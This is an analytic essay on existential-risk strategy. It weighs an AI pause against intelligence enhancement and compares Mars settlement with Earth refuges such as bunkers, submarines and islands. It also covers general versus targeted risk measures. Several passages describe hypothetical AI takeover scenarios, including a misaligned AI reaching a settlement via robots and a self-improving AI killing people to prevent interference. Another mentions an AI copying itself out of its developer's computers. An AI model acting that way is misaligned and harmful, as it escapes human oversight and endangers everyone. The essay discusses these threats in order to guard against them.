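Enhancement is a better reason for a long pause, but how much better depends on what ordinary researchers can achieve without it. At McAleese's rate, they would lower the risk by 33 percentage points in a 33-year pause. If enhanced colleagues made research 50% more productive in the last ten years, the risk would fall by another 5 points. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the pause itself. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt in any case, believe that ordinary researchers may never solve alignment. If so, the first 23 years would lower the risk very little, and almost all of the benefit would depend on what enhanced researchers achieved in the last ten.

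### Whether AI could shorten the wait

AI could speed up the research in either project, but much of the delay has other causes. Suppose an enhancement programme needs 5 years of research, one year for IVF and pregnancy, and 25 years for the children to grow up and train. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall from 31 years to 26.5. A more accurate genetic score would produce cleverer children without making them grow up sooner.

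Settlement has more to gain from AI than enhancement does, because robots could do physical work as well as design. They could build factories on the Moon or Mars around the clock, and each factory could make parts for the next. But if engineers discovered a mistake on Mars, they might still wait two years for a spare part from Earth. The robots would also give a misaligned AI another way to reach the settlement.

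AI could shorten the timeline most for enhancement methods that work on adults, because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. If it helped scientists find a drug, gene therapy or implant that made adults much more intelligent, existing researchers could benefit within a few years of its approval. Trials would still take time, because people would need to know whether the treatment damaged memory or judgement years later. It would be dangerous to put someone with subtly impaired judgement in charge of alignment.

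Progress on an intelligence-enhancing treatment would probably come from the same general AI systems that speed up AI research, and developers are using them for AI research first. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. If that works, it would do the job intended for enhanced people, decades earlier. If it fails because nobody can check what the system proposes, using a similar system to redesign human brains would raise the same problem, although researchers could at least test a drug on a few volunteers before everyone depends on it.

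A halt could allow specialised tools. A program that predicts what a gene variant does in a brain cell needs no general ability to plan or persuade, and a treaty could permit it while forbidding larger general systems. The treaty would then need a boundary between the two that inspectors could enforce for decades, while the permitted tools kept improving.

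## Shelters on Earth and the risks that settlement adds

In an online discussion, Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explained that sceptics of the case for Mars do not deny that a colony there could help against dangers other than AI, but think shelters on Earth could provide similar benefits much more cheaply and easily. In the same discussion, Paul Crowley asked whether a permanent, self-sustaining colony would reduce existential risk much more than an equally well-funded system of disaster shelters on Earth.

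Wiblin's version compares the prices of similar protection, while Crowley's compares how much protection the same money buys. The answers could differ if the first few shelters provide a lot of protection for their price but each further one adds less.

### What a refuge can do

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) describes a refuge as useful only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could.

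Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes that researchers had proposed and found that refuges would matter in few of them. He classed some, including runaway AI, as "overkill" because they would destroy the refuge too. Others are "underkill" because enough people would survive without a refuge. Even an all-out nuclear war would leave many survivors at first. He cites a 1979 estimate that such a war between the United States and Russia would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans within thirty days.

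Some people already live in accidental refuges. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, submarine crews spend months underwater, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry. A new refuge would be essential to human survival only if a disaster killed all these people.

Beckstead found only two disasters in which people in a purpose-built refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and a war with cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons designed to spread long-lasting radiation. He thought both were doubtful, because an attacker would have to make a special effort to infect isolated peoples, and there was no public record of anyone building a cobalt bomb.

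Refuges might also help after a volcanic eruption or nuclear war that ruined harvests. Suppose a billion survivors have enough stored food for one year, but harvests fail for five. If they share it equally, they will all starve. A hidden refuge with five years of food would save its residents, although an armed group that seized a grain store might survive too. People in a refuge could also preserve technical knowledge, which would matter if isolated peoples never rebuilt industrial civilisation.

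Beckstead doubted that refuges would do better against unforeseen disasters than against known ones, since most known disasters are too large or too small for a refuge to matter. He guessed that work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would help more than refuges.

Turchin and Green are more optimistic in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*. Asteroids 10 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometre across, and those 100 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer again. If refuges matter only for the middle size, they are useful in about 3 percent of these impacts, and only about 0.1 percent are too large for a refuge to survive. So a refuge could survive most of the impacts that threaten humanity.

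This argument works well for natural disasters, whose size is a matter of chance. It is much weaker for an engineered virus or a superintelligence, because an intelligent enemy that wanted to kill everyone could keep going until it succeeded.

Beckstead's conditions also apply to a Mars settlement. If enough people survived on Earth to rebuild, humanity would need neither a bunker nor the settlement to survive.

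### Bunkers, submarines and islands

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, proposed that the best refuges would be completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. Underground refuges tend to overheat, so engineers could pipe the heat into groundwater or build the refuges in ice. Chemists could make food from simple ingredients, which takes less energy than growing plants. Some people should always live in the refuge, since a disaster might come without warning.

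Turchin and Green prefer submarines, because navies already have them and they are hard to find. The table shows their rough estimates.

| Refuge | Cost | People | Time it could last alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing navy submarines, with extra supplies and more women in the crews | $1 million to $100 million | about 1,000 | 4 months |
| One old submarine, rebuilt | about $1 billion | 100–300 | 6 months |
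| One purpose-built submarine | $2 billion | 200–500 | 2 years or more |
| A fleet of about ten purpose-built submarines | $100 billion | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more |
| The same fleet, with an island port for each submarine | $200 billion | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years |

They think a refuge in space would cost at least $1 trillion and take decades to build.

A submarine could carry enough food to last longer than most of these times. A US Navy Ohio-class submarine has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles that weigh 1,416 tons in total. If it carried the same weight of supplies instead, each crew member could use 5 kilograms a day for five years. By then the submarine would probably need a dock for repairs.

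Turchin and Green think submarines could help people survive pandemics, radioactive fallout, and perhaps disasters that nobody has thought of. They estimate a 1 to 10 percent chance that submarines would save humanity, depending on the disaster.

Islands are better suited as refuges from disasters that are less violent but last longer. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, note that American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 flu because of its quarantine. One of their favourite candidates is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 residents, 3,000 sheep and no airport. Islands are vulnerable to tsunamis, and migrating birds could bring diseases despite a quarantine of ships.

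Larger islands could preserve more of modern civilisation. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would probably cope best if dust or smoke blocked the sun. According to the University of Otago, where Wilson works, all five could probably feed themselves even in an extreme nuclear winter.

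An earlier study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, scored islands from 0 to 1 as refuges from a severe biological threat. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58.

These countries still depend on trade. Boyd and Wilson warn that society in New Zealand could break down rapidly if the country could no longer import fuel and essential components. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would cope with a global catastrophe, also lists medicine as a weak point for islands that do not make their own. A Mars settlement would have the same problem and would also have to manufacture its air.

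Turchin and Green's figures allow a rough answer to Wiblin and Crowley. Suppose one rebuilt submarine costing $1 billion has a 1 percent chance of saving humanity in a disaster that kills everyone else, and a $1 trillion settlement has a 70 percent chance. Each $1 billion spent would add one percentage point to the chance of survival if spent on the submarine, and 0.07 points if spent on the settlement. The submarine adds about 14 times as much per dollar, which supports Wiblin.

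But the settlement might be the better choice with a much larger budget. If each fleet of ten submarines had an independent 10 percent chance of saving humanity, eleven fleets would have a 69 percent chance and cost $1.1 trillion, about as much as the settlement. In practice the fleets would share weaknesses, so their combined chance would be lower.

A settlement might also cost less than it seems. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to space missions that would happen anyway for science, politics or business. If SpaceX builds a Martian city for other reasons, the only added cost of protection is making the city self-sufficient.

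### Where distance is worth paying for

A distant settlement would protect people better than shelters in a few disasters. Turchin and Green mention a very large asteroid impact, several lethal diseases that persist in the environment, and severe warming that never reverses. In each case, people in a shelter might survive but never be able to leave. Settlers on Mars would already have homes that did not depend on Earth recovering.

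Distance also protects against other people. Desperate or infected survivors might reach an island or break into a bunker, but they could not reach Mars without a working space industry.

Neither kind of refuge offers much protection against a superintelligence. Like Beckstead, Turchin and Green consider a malicious one "always overkill". They think refuges could help against the lesser danger of a computer virus that turned military robots and drones on people, because submarine crews and islanders could wait until the machines ran out of power.

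They also suggest that a hostile AI might not bother to hunt down small, remote groups that posed no immediate risk to it, although it could change its mind later. This possibility favours Kerguelen over Mars, where settlers would need technology that could make them a threat.

### Mars as insurance

*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, defends Elon Musk's fear of extinction, which The Economist had dismissed as "claptrap". It estimates that natural disasters have at most about a one in a million chance per year of ending humanity. With 7.2 billion people alive, that is equivalent to 7,200 deaths a year on average. The post puts the risk from human-made dangers far higher and also counts the loss of all future generations, so it considers a few billion dollars a reasonable price for reducing the risk.

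That is an argument for insurance in general, and a few billion dollars would buy one or two of Turchin and Green's submarines but not a city on Mars. The post accepts that refuges on Earth would be much cheaper and says it is "somewhat unclear" whether space refuges are the best use of money. It adds that the Moon would have nearly the same advantages as Mars.

An appendix shows how much the case for turning Mars into a second living planet depends on the value people place on the distant future. In its example, Europeans spend €11.5 billion a year on protecting nature for its own sake, which buys one more year of a healthy environment. Life on Earth may last another billion years. If every year counts equally, those years are worth about 10 billion billion euros, more than a hundred thousand times the size of the world economy. By that reasoning, a living Mars would be worth almost any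 price.

If people instead value each year 1 percent less than the year before, €11.5 billion a year forever is worth only about €1.2 trillion today, which would pay for little more than the cheapest space refuge.

One reader objected that even after a nuclear war and a massive pandemic, Earth would be a paradise compared with Mars. A reply pointed out that the sealed, self-sufficient habitats developed for Mars would also make excellent refuges on Earth. Engineers could get much of the benefit by building them here first. Turchin and Green suggest Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where researchers already run a simulated Mars base. If people cannot make a settlement there self-sufficient, they will not manage it on Mars.

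### The price for Mars and its residents

Some objections apply even to one small settlement. The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that people should not colonise Mars because doing so would violate a principle of scientific conservation. The principle forbids destructive or significantly invasive investigation of an object of scientific interest if the investigation threatens what makes the object valuable, or if a less invasive alternative is good enough. Settlers would bring microbes and dig up the ground, which might destroy evidence about the planet's past.

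Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, accepts the principle for the sake of argument but thinks human survival outweighs it. He imagines a newly discovered pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer, which archaeologists could reach only by destroying the pyramid and everything else in it. He thinks it would clearly be permissible to do so. If saving many lives justifies destroying a pyramid, he argues, saving the whole species justifies disturbing Mars, even if the settlement is likely to fail or is only a stepping stone to a better home.

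In the example, the pyramid holds the best hope of a cure, but Stoner denies that Mars is the best hope of survival. He would rather spend the money on asteroid detection, seed banks and ways of preserving knowledge on Earth. Gottlieb answers that asteroid detection protects only against asteroids, and cites Beckstead's doubts about refuges. But most of those doubts apply to Mars too. Gottlieb concedes that he has not shown that people have a duty to settle Mars, which would take a full comparison with measures such as reducing nuclear weapons.

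The settlers themselves might suffer. Whoever controlled the air supply could control everyone, so a settlement might easily become authoritarian. Gottlieb describes a dilemma raised by another philosopher, Tony Milligan: a settlement that is too illiberal may not be worth founding, while one that allows too much freedom may not survive. Nobody knows whether people can reliably have children in Martian gravity, which is about 38 percent of Earth's. Gottlieb suggests that if they cannot, pregnant women could live in a rotating station that simulates Earth's gravity.

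### War between worlds

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space has already made people less safe. Ballistic missiles, which travel through space, cut the warning of a nuclear attack to about half an hour. Technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them toward it. Settlements might become independent and then hostile. Deudney would give up on colonising space for the foreseeable future and use it for purposes such as arms control and monitoring Earth.

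*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019) gives a traditional estimate of one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction. If people could steer asteroids of that size, and the yearly chance that somebody would use one as a weapon were higher than this estimate, the technology would create more asteroid risk than it removed. A small settlement could not move such an asteroid, but a large space industry might.

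In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres predicted that people who spread through space would eventually evolve into many species with different cultures, religions and political systems. Without a common government, each would have to fear the others. Torres compared this to the "warre" described by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people live in constant anxiety even when nobody is fighting.

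The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of worlds. Two worlds make one pair of possible enemies, ten worlds make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. However, most pairs might be too far apart to matter to each other.

In a paper replying to Torres, Ćirković argues that beings who had moved beyond biological evolution would probably lose the territorial instincts behind much human violence. This is his weakest point, because a machine with no such instincts could still attack a rival that threatened its goals. Ćirković concedes that differing goals and ideologies can cause conflict, but he thinks Torres has to show that they would usually lead to war.

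His argument about logistics is better. An army would take years or centuries to reach another star, while the defenders could prepare and, if necessary, destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. Anyone who wanted resources could go to one of billions of undefended stars instead. He also dismisses Torres's fear of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and it would take at least ten million years.

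These points apply to wars between stars and are less reassuring about a war between Earth and Mars. A missile could travel between the two planets in months, and a settlement's sealed buildings would be easy to damage. Ćirković thinks it is naive to expect a colony on Mars to lead to deadly conflict any more than life on Earth will anyway. He may be right about a small colony that still needs supplies from Earth. The risk is greater once the colony is self-sufficient, because it could then survive a war that destroyed Earth, and both sides would know it.

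In *The nutshell kings* (2022), Ćirković adds that people already have weapons that could ruin the only planet they live on. This is also a fair reply to Deudney, because giving up on Mars would not remove any nuclear missiles. Settling Mars might, however, give people new reasons to build them.

### Suffering on many worlds

Torres worries most that expansion would multiply suffering. With enough worlds settled, someone would probably run computer simulations containing billions of conscious beings in agony. Others might create new ecosystems in which wild animals starve and eat each other as they do on Earth.

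Ćirković objects that this worry is based on the misery and leaves out the happiness. Animals would still suffer on Earth if humans died out, and other intelligent species might settle the galaxy and treat its inhabitants worse. He also argues that the worry depends on negative utilitarianism, the minority view that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

Suppose people settle a thousand worlds like Earth, 990 of them happy and ten ruled by torturers. Someone who adds up happiness and suffering would probably consider this a great success, but someone who thinks that nothing can make up for torture would not. People can hold the second view without being utilitarians.

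A settlement of a few thousand people could not cause suffering on this scale, but it could be the first step toward a civilisation that did. Governments could try to allow one settlement on Mars as a refuge and forbid others, but once the settlers could live without supplies from Earth, they would have few peaceful ways to enforce the ban.

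## When a general measure is worth taking

A general measure has to justify its cost in the same way as a targeted one. For each threat, multiply its probability by the share of it that the measure removes, and add up the results. Then subtract any risk that the measure adds, divide by the cost, and compare the answer with what the best targeted measure would achieve for the same money:

value per unit of cost = (p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + …) / cost

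Here p is the probability of a threat and r is the share of it that the measure removes. If the measure makes a threat worse, r is negative for that threat.

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 each over the next hundred years. A programme that cut both by a tenth would lower total risk by about 0.67 percentage points. If it also raised the risk from AI by a tenth, from 10 to 11 percent, that would add 1 point, for a net increase of about 0.33 points. The effects would cancel out if the risk from AI rose to about 10.7 percent.

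Adding up the points is slightly inaccurate because, for example, a pandemic defence achieves nothing if AI has already killed everyone. The exact figures are a gain of 0.58 points without the side effect and a loss of 0.36 points with it. This correction is tiny compared with the uncertainty in Ord's estimates.

If the programme has no side effects and costs $10 billion, it lowers risk by 0.067 percentage points per billion dollars. Alignment research would do equally well if a billion dollars lowered the risk from AI from 10 to 9.933 percent. A general measure protects against several threats, but it competes for funding with targeted work on AI, which Ord thinks is a larger threat than all the others combined.

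### Why the sign is hard to know

The other threats on Ord's list add up to about 9 percentage points, so a small increase in the risk from AI can outweigh a large benefit elsewhere. Raising the risk from AI by a hundredth, from 10 to 10.1 percent, would cancel the benefit of eliminating the existential risk from nuclear war. Nobody could rule out a side effect of that size from a measure that made people richer, better educated or better at science, however harmless it looked.

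Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, illustrates how faster ordinary progress could reduce the risk of extinction. He supposes a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that the nuclear war causes extinction. If faster development took humanity through the same period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. Beckstead thinks humanity can expect to last about 10 billion years, so this reduction is worth 100 years of civilisation. He concedes that somebody else might do a similar calculation and find that faster development loses 100 years, and claims only that the effects are unlikely to cancel out.

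Even slowing AI down could do more harm than good in some circumstances. McAleese points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that if chips kept getting cheaper during a delay, many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence afterwards, and small groups would have less money for safety. Large companies could reduce this danger by buying more hardware now, so that one of them would probably build superintelligence first, but that might make it arrive sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests speeding up some AI research now, so that fewer easy improvements are left to find all at once when AI takes over the research.

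McAleese favors actions that are very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios, such as research on existential risk, AI safety research, keeping the peace and making key decision-makers more aware of existential risk.

In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used side effects to choose between two targeted efforts. Ng recommended concentrating on catastrophic climate change because stressing that danger does little harm, whereas premature regulation of AI could deprive people of large benefits. Ng also thought AI was far from able to improve itself, which was a much more reasonable view in 2018 than it is now that AI agents do a growing share of AI research. The ranking therefore needs revisiting, even if the method is sound.

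A measure can be worth taking even when it is unclear whether it would raise or lower overall risk. Suppose the $10 billion programme is equally likely to raise the risk from AI by a tenth or to have no effect on it. On average, the programme still lowers overall risk by 0.17 points. But if a cheap study could show which is true, people could go ahead only if the programme had no effect on AI risk, and the average reduction would double to 0.33 points.

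Whether the programme is worth having also depends on the risk estimates. If Ord's figure for AI were three times too high, raising that risk by a tenth would add only 0.33 percentage points, and the programme would be worth having despite this side effect.

### Threats that look for gaps

How much of a threat a measure removes depends on whether the threat responds to it. An asteroid is no more likely to hit a country without shelters, but a burglar who finds the front door locked tries the back door.

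Suppose a danger could reach people by any of ten routes, and a general programme closes some of them. The table shows the chance that the programme stops each of three kinds of danger.

| Routes closed | Danger that takes one route at random | Opponent that can try three routes | Opponent that can try all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 47% | 0% |
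| 9 | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Closing any one route is worth 10 points against a random danger. Against an opponent with three tries, closing the last two routes is worth more than closing the first eight. Against an opponent that can try every route, closing the first nine is worth nothing. General measures usually close some routes against many dangers, so they work well against random dangers and badly against an opponent that can try every route.

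Many threats fall in between. A virus mutates but doesn't plan. Someone designing a virus can study the available vaccines and choose a design that gets around them, but cannot redesign it once it is spreading.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify dangers by how they reach the last survivors. A "ubiquity" risk is everywhere at once, like a deadly burst of gamma rays striking the whole planet, and people could escape it only by living somewhere else. A "vector" risk, such as a pandemic, travels with people, so an isolated shelter can keep it out. In an "agency" risk, someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. One of their examples is an AI that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering. They think this would also be hard to stop earlier, since nobody would have foreseen it and it would grow in very few steps.

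In their formula p = c × g × e, this makes both g and e high, meaning that an AI that got past prevention would probably cause a global catastrophe and then probably kill the survivors. Suppose c is 11 percent and g and e are both 95 percent, so that p is about 10 percent, Ord's estimate. Lowering e to 90 percent, for example with refuges, would lower p by about half a percentage point, as would lowering c from 11 to 10.4 percent. Halving c would lower p by about 5 points, ten times as much.

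Response has some value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that when a danger grows in only a few steps, blocking even one of them helps a great deal. If an AI had to copy itself out of its developer's computers before it could do anything else, guarding that exit might be the most valuable response. But people can guard a step only if they know which one it is, so this is a targeted measure.

Prevention also involves a less capable opponent, because before a superintelligence exists, people only have to influence the companies and governments that might build it. These also look for gaps, such as a country without rules or a kind of research that a treaty omits, but they are no cleverer than the people writing the rules. A general measure can help at this stage even though nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, because it is meant to change what people do before one exists.

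Ord's 10 percent estimate already assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to deal with AI. McAleese thinks the figure would probably be far higher without that effort. A general programme that hired many people away from alignment would therefore raise the risk from AI, even if its own work had nothing to do with AI. Anyone using the rule should count this added risk against the programme.

### Broad and targeted efforts

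Beckstead's thesis distinguishes broad from targeted ways of influencing the far future. A broad effort, such as better education for talented young people, relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. A targeted effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, aims at a specific effect. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in between. Beckstead writes in the thesis that nobody knows which approach is better. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he described the choice as one between working on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever comes.

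Several writers quoted in EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* use historical examples to argue for broad efforts. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people to be able to talk over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, but becoming a teacher or opposing political and religious threats to science would help the people who would eventually invent one. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, who would have known almost nothing of modern economics, biology or computing and would have chosen the wrong specific cause, but might correctly have chosen world peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who wants to prevent the end of the world and spends his life studying the Devil.

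Ord replied that these comparisons may be misleading, because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed after the middle of the twentieth century. The person in 1500 lived nearly four centuries before the telephone, but someone worried about superintelligence may have only a few years and can already examine systems that resemble it. In the 1930 thought experiment from *The Precipice*, the best choice would have changed within a decade, because a physicist could do nothing specific about nuclear weapons in 1930 but could do a great deal after the discovery of fission in 1938.

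Ord also observed that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones. If each doubling of either budget brings the same benefit as the previous doubling of that budget, the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to current spending. So if broad work gets 10,000 times as much money, the next dollar should go there only if doubling its budget would be worth at least 10,000 times as much as doubling the budget for targeted work.

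This argument works against general education or economic growth. It is weaker against measures that help with many threats but that few people fund, such as early detection of new hazards, because neglect depends on the particular project rather than its breadth.

The EA Forum article also distinguishes the number of paths from an action to its benefit from the number of steps in each path. Handing out mosquito nets has one short path, in which people get the nets, hang them up and avoid bites, while promoting peace has many long ones. Long paths are less likely to succeed. If a path has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of going right, it succeeds only about a third of the time. Having several paths compensates, since three independent paths of that length give about a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

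Enhancement can help in many ways, but it takes many steps, because children have to be born, grow up, choose useful careers and then make discoveries. A finished settlement can protect against a broad range of threats and still be quite direct, with only a few steps between a disaster on Earth and the survival of humanity.

Beckstead became less sceptical of targeted efforts over time, according to Wiblin's (2017) *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. By then he was helping to direct grants for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and described AI and engineered pandemics as its priorities among global catastrophic risks. He still thought it plausible that well-functioning institutions in powerful countries mattered most. He thought the answer depended on how big the specific risks are, how much people can reduce them, and how likely the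 future is to go well if no catastrophe happens.

### Finding the threat first

People can prepare for an unknown threat with general measures, but they can also try to identify the threat and then take a targeted measure against it.

One writer uses a game to argue for searching for unknown threats. There are 100 possible extinction events, and every turn carries some chance that one of them happens. Removing a known category of events takes one turn. Removing an unknown category takes three, two to uncover it and one to remove it. If 82 of the events are unknown and every event is its own category, the player needs 264 turns to remove everything and spends 164 of them, or 62 percent, on uncovering. The writer concludes that players should spend their early turns searching.

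The numbers partly support this. Most of the work is searching, but that doesn't mean searching should come first. A player who removes a known category eliminates its whole risk in one turn, but finding and removing an unknown category of the same size eliminates only a third as much risk per turn. The known categories should therefore come first unless the unknown ones are more than three times as large.

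Ord's figures give a more mixed order. Removing the risk from AI would save 10 points in a turn, and removing the risk from engineered pandemics would save 3.3. If his 3.3 points of unforeseen risk came from one undiscovered threat, finding and removing it would save 1.1 points per turn, less than either of those but well above the 0.1 for nuclear war. If that risk were spread over ten undiscovered threats, finding and removing each would save about 0.11 points per turn, only slightly more than for nuclear war. In reality nobody can remove the risk from AI in one turn, and when a known threat is very hard to reduce, searching for unknown ones becomes more attractive.

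Money for general preparation could also be spent on searching for unforeseen threats. If a search finds a share d of the unforeseen risk, and a targeted measure removes a share t of what the search found, together they remove d × t of the unforeseen risk. Suppose general preparation would remove 10 percent of that risk for the same money, and a targeted measure removes half of any identified threat. The search is then better if it finds more than 20 percent of the unforeseen risk.

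By Dickens's reasoning, that is easier for dangers that are already possible, so general preparation is more useful against those that depend on future inventions. Finding a danger can also help someone cause it. If someone publishes a method for making a virus more lethal, vaccine makers learn of the threat, but anyone who wants to use the method also learns how. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest restricting access to dangerous information, which would protect against many kinds of malicious attack, whatever the target.

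### Saving until the threat is clear

Another option is to invest the money and spend it when a threat appears. Dickens suggested a long-term fund that would pay out only when the probability of an existential catastrophe was high enough. At a real return of 5 percent a year, $1 billion would grow to about $11.5 billion in fifty years, and by then the fund's managers would know which danger they faced.

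A fund is the most general measure, since its managers can spend the money on anything for sale. It fails if the catastrophe comes before the payout, or if the remedy takes longer to prepare than the warning lasts. Three years is too short to raise a child into a 25-year-old researcher or to finish a self-sufficient settlement, however much money is available. A fund would work best against a threat that gives decades of notice, and for remedies that people can buy quickly.

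Some people would similarly wait for an aligned superintelligence to solve most problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some tasks. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value. But treaties can take years to negotiate, and some opportunities disappear. For example, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of having everything, so they could agree in advance to share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to.

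Waiting also makes sense only if people will have time to decide later. The same paper imagines a century of technological change compressed into ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on a reply to the Soviet ultimatum. Money saved for later would not have helped him much. An early budget is better spent on things that shorten later delays, such as trained staff, tested plans and a treaty that some countries have already signed.

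### When more danger makes protection worth less

Ng showed in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) that a higher probability of extinction may increase or decrease people's willingness to reduce it. People usually assume that they should pay more to prevent extinction the more likely it is.

Ng uses the example of a house at risk from a bushfire. The higher the risk, the less sense it makes to redecorate, since the new wallpaper will probably burn. It makes more sense to clear the trees around the house, because there is more risk to remove. But the house may still burn down in some other way, which makes clearing the trees less worthwhile.

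In a simplified version, the value of protection is the number of extra centuries humanity can expect to survive. The table compares halving a per-century risk of 10 percent with halving one of 20 percent.

| What happens | Gain at 10% risk | Gain at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| High risk this century, 1% per century afterwards; people halve it this century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
| Same risk every century; people halve it this century only | 0.5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
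| Same risk every century; people halve it for good | 10 centuries | 5 centuries |

More danger makes protection more valuable in the first row, as people expect, but less valuable in the last row, because a future that remains dangerous is shorter and so worth less. Ng's model resembles the last row. According to Dickens, it assumes that a single investment permanently cuts the risk by a fixed proportion, whatever the initial risk.

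Dickens questioned both assumptions. He thought people could probably cut a high risk by a larger proportion than a low one, perhaps because nobody has yet taken the easy precautions. For example, the same money might halve a 10 percent risk but cut a 20 percent risk by three-quarters, to 5 percent. The gain in the last row would then be 15 centuries instead of 5, and the money would again do more good in the more dangerous world. He also doubted that one investment could lower the risk forever, though he didn't think that assumption was obviously wrong. If the benefit fades, the result is closer to the second row, where the level of danger makes no difference.

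Ng's distinction between risks that people can reduce and those they can't is more useful for choosing general measures. Someone who is 90 percent sure that superintelligence will soon kill everyone, whatever anyone does, should value a later pandemic defence at about a tenth of its usual worth. If they instead think alignment research or a halt could lower that risk, they should value those far more highly. Fear of AI is therefore a poor reason to build a settlement that protects mainly against other threats, because the more likely someone thinks AI is to kill everyone, the less they should expect anyone to be alive to use the settlement.

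### Five general measures

Forecasting, coordination, better institutions, settlement and enhancement all help against several threats. An "unknown threat" can mean a danger nobody has identified or a superintelligence whose actions nobody can predict, and the table shows how each measure fits these two meanings.

| Measure | Against an unidentified danger | Against a superintelligence | How it could add risk |
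|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | finds some dangers early | can show when to stop building | gives people dangerous ideas |
| Coordination | speeds up a joint response | could make a halt possible | spreads failures between countries |
| Better institutions | acts on warnings | puts competent people in charge before launch | makes states more capable rivals |
| Settlement | leaves survivors if the danger stays on Earth | rarely helps | could let one party dominate space |
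| Enhancement | supplies better researchers | helps alignment, mainly during a halt | speeds up AI development |

Forecasting reduces risk only if people act on it. If a warning system has a 50 percent chance of spotting a new danger and governments heed one warning in ten, they will act on only 5 percent of new dangers. Better detection could at most double that share, while persuading governments to listen could raise it up to tenfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes agreeing beforehand on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. That way, officials would debate what to do before the pressure was at its worst.

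Coordination can help against unknown threats in both senses. Countries that trust each other can share a vaccine for a disease nobody expected, and they can also agree not to build something that none of them could control. AI might help rivals reach such an agreement without revealing their secrets, by negotiating for them, reporting only the final agreement and then forgetting everything else. The main drawback, according to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is that closer ties can let a failure in one country spread to others. Monitoring tools that verify a treaty could also help a government spy on its citizens and set up a lasting tyranny.

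Improving institutions takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends getting responsible and technically competent people into positions of power early, because political terms last for years. It also recommends giving public servants secure access to the best AI tools. Both measures would help with most dangers. But a more capable government is also better at racing its rivals, and how much these measures protect against superintelligence depends on what the government wants.

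Suppose a self-sufficient space settlement would survive 70 percent of pandemics that killed everyone on Earth, half of unforeseen disasters and 5 percent of AI catastrophes. Using Ord's estimates, it would reduce existential risk by 4.5 percentage points, only 0.5 of which would come from AI. If the settlement cost $1 trillion, a $10 billion coordination programme would need to cut the combined risk from the same three threats by about a quarter of one percent of its current level to do as much per dollar. The settlement would last longer, whereas a treaty can collapse when a government changes.

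Unlike coordination, the settlement would also add a risk that one party comes to dominate humanity for good. Its builders would need a large space industry, and *How to make the future better* warns that one country or company could use resources in space to turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority without fighting anyone. The energy available there could be around a billion times what Earth receives from sunlight. If the settlement has only a 5 percent chance of being ready in time, its expected benefit falls from 4.5 points to about 0.23. An added 1 in 400 chance of permanent domination would cancel that benefit. International rules for sharing space resources could reduce the danger, but settling early leaves less time to write them.

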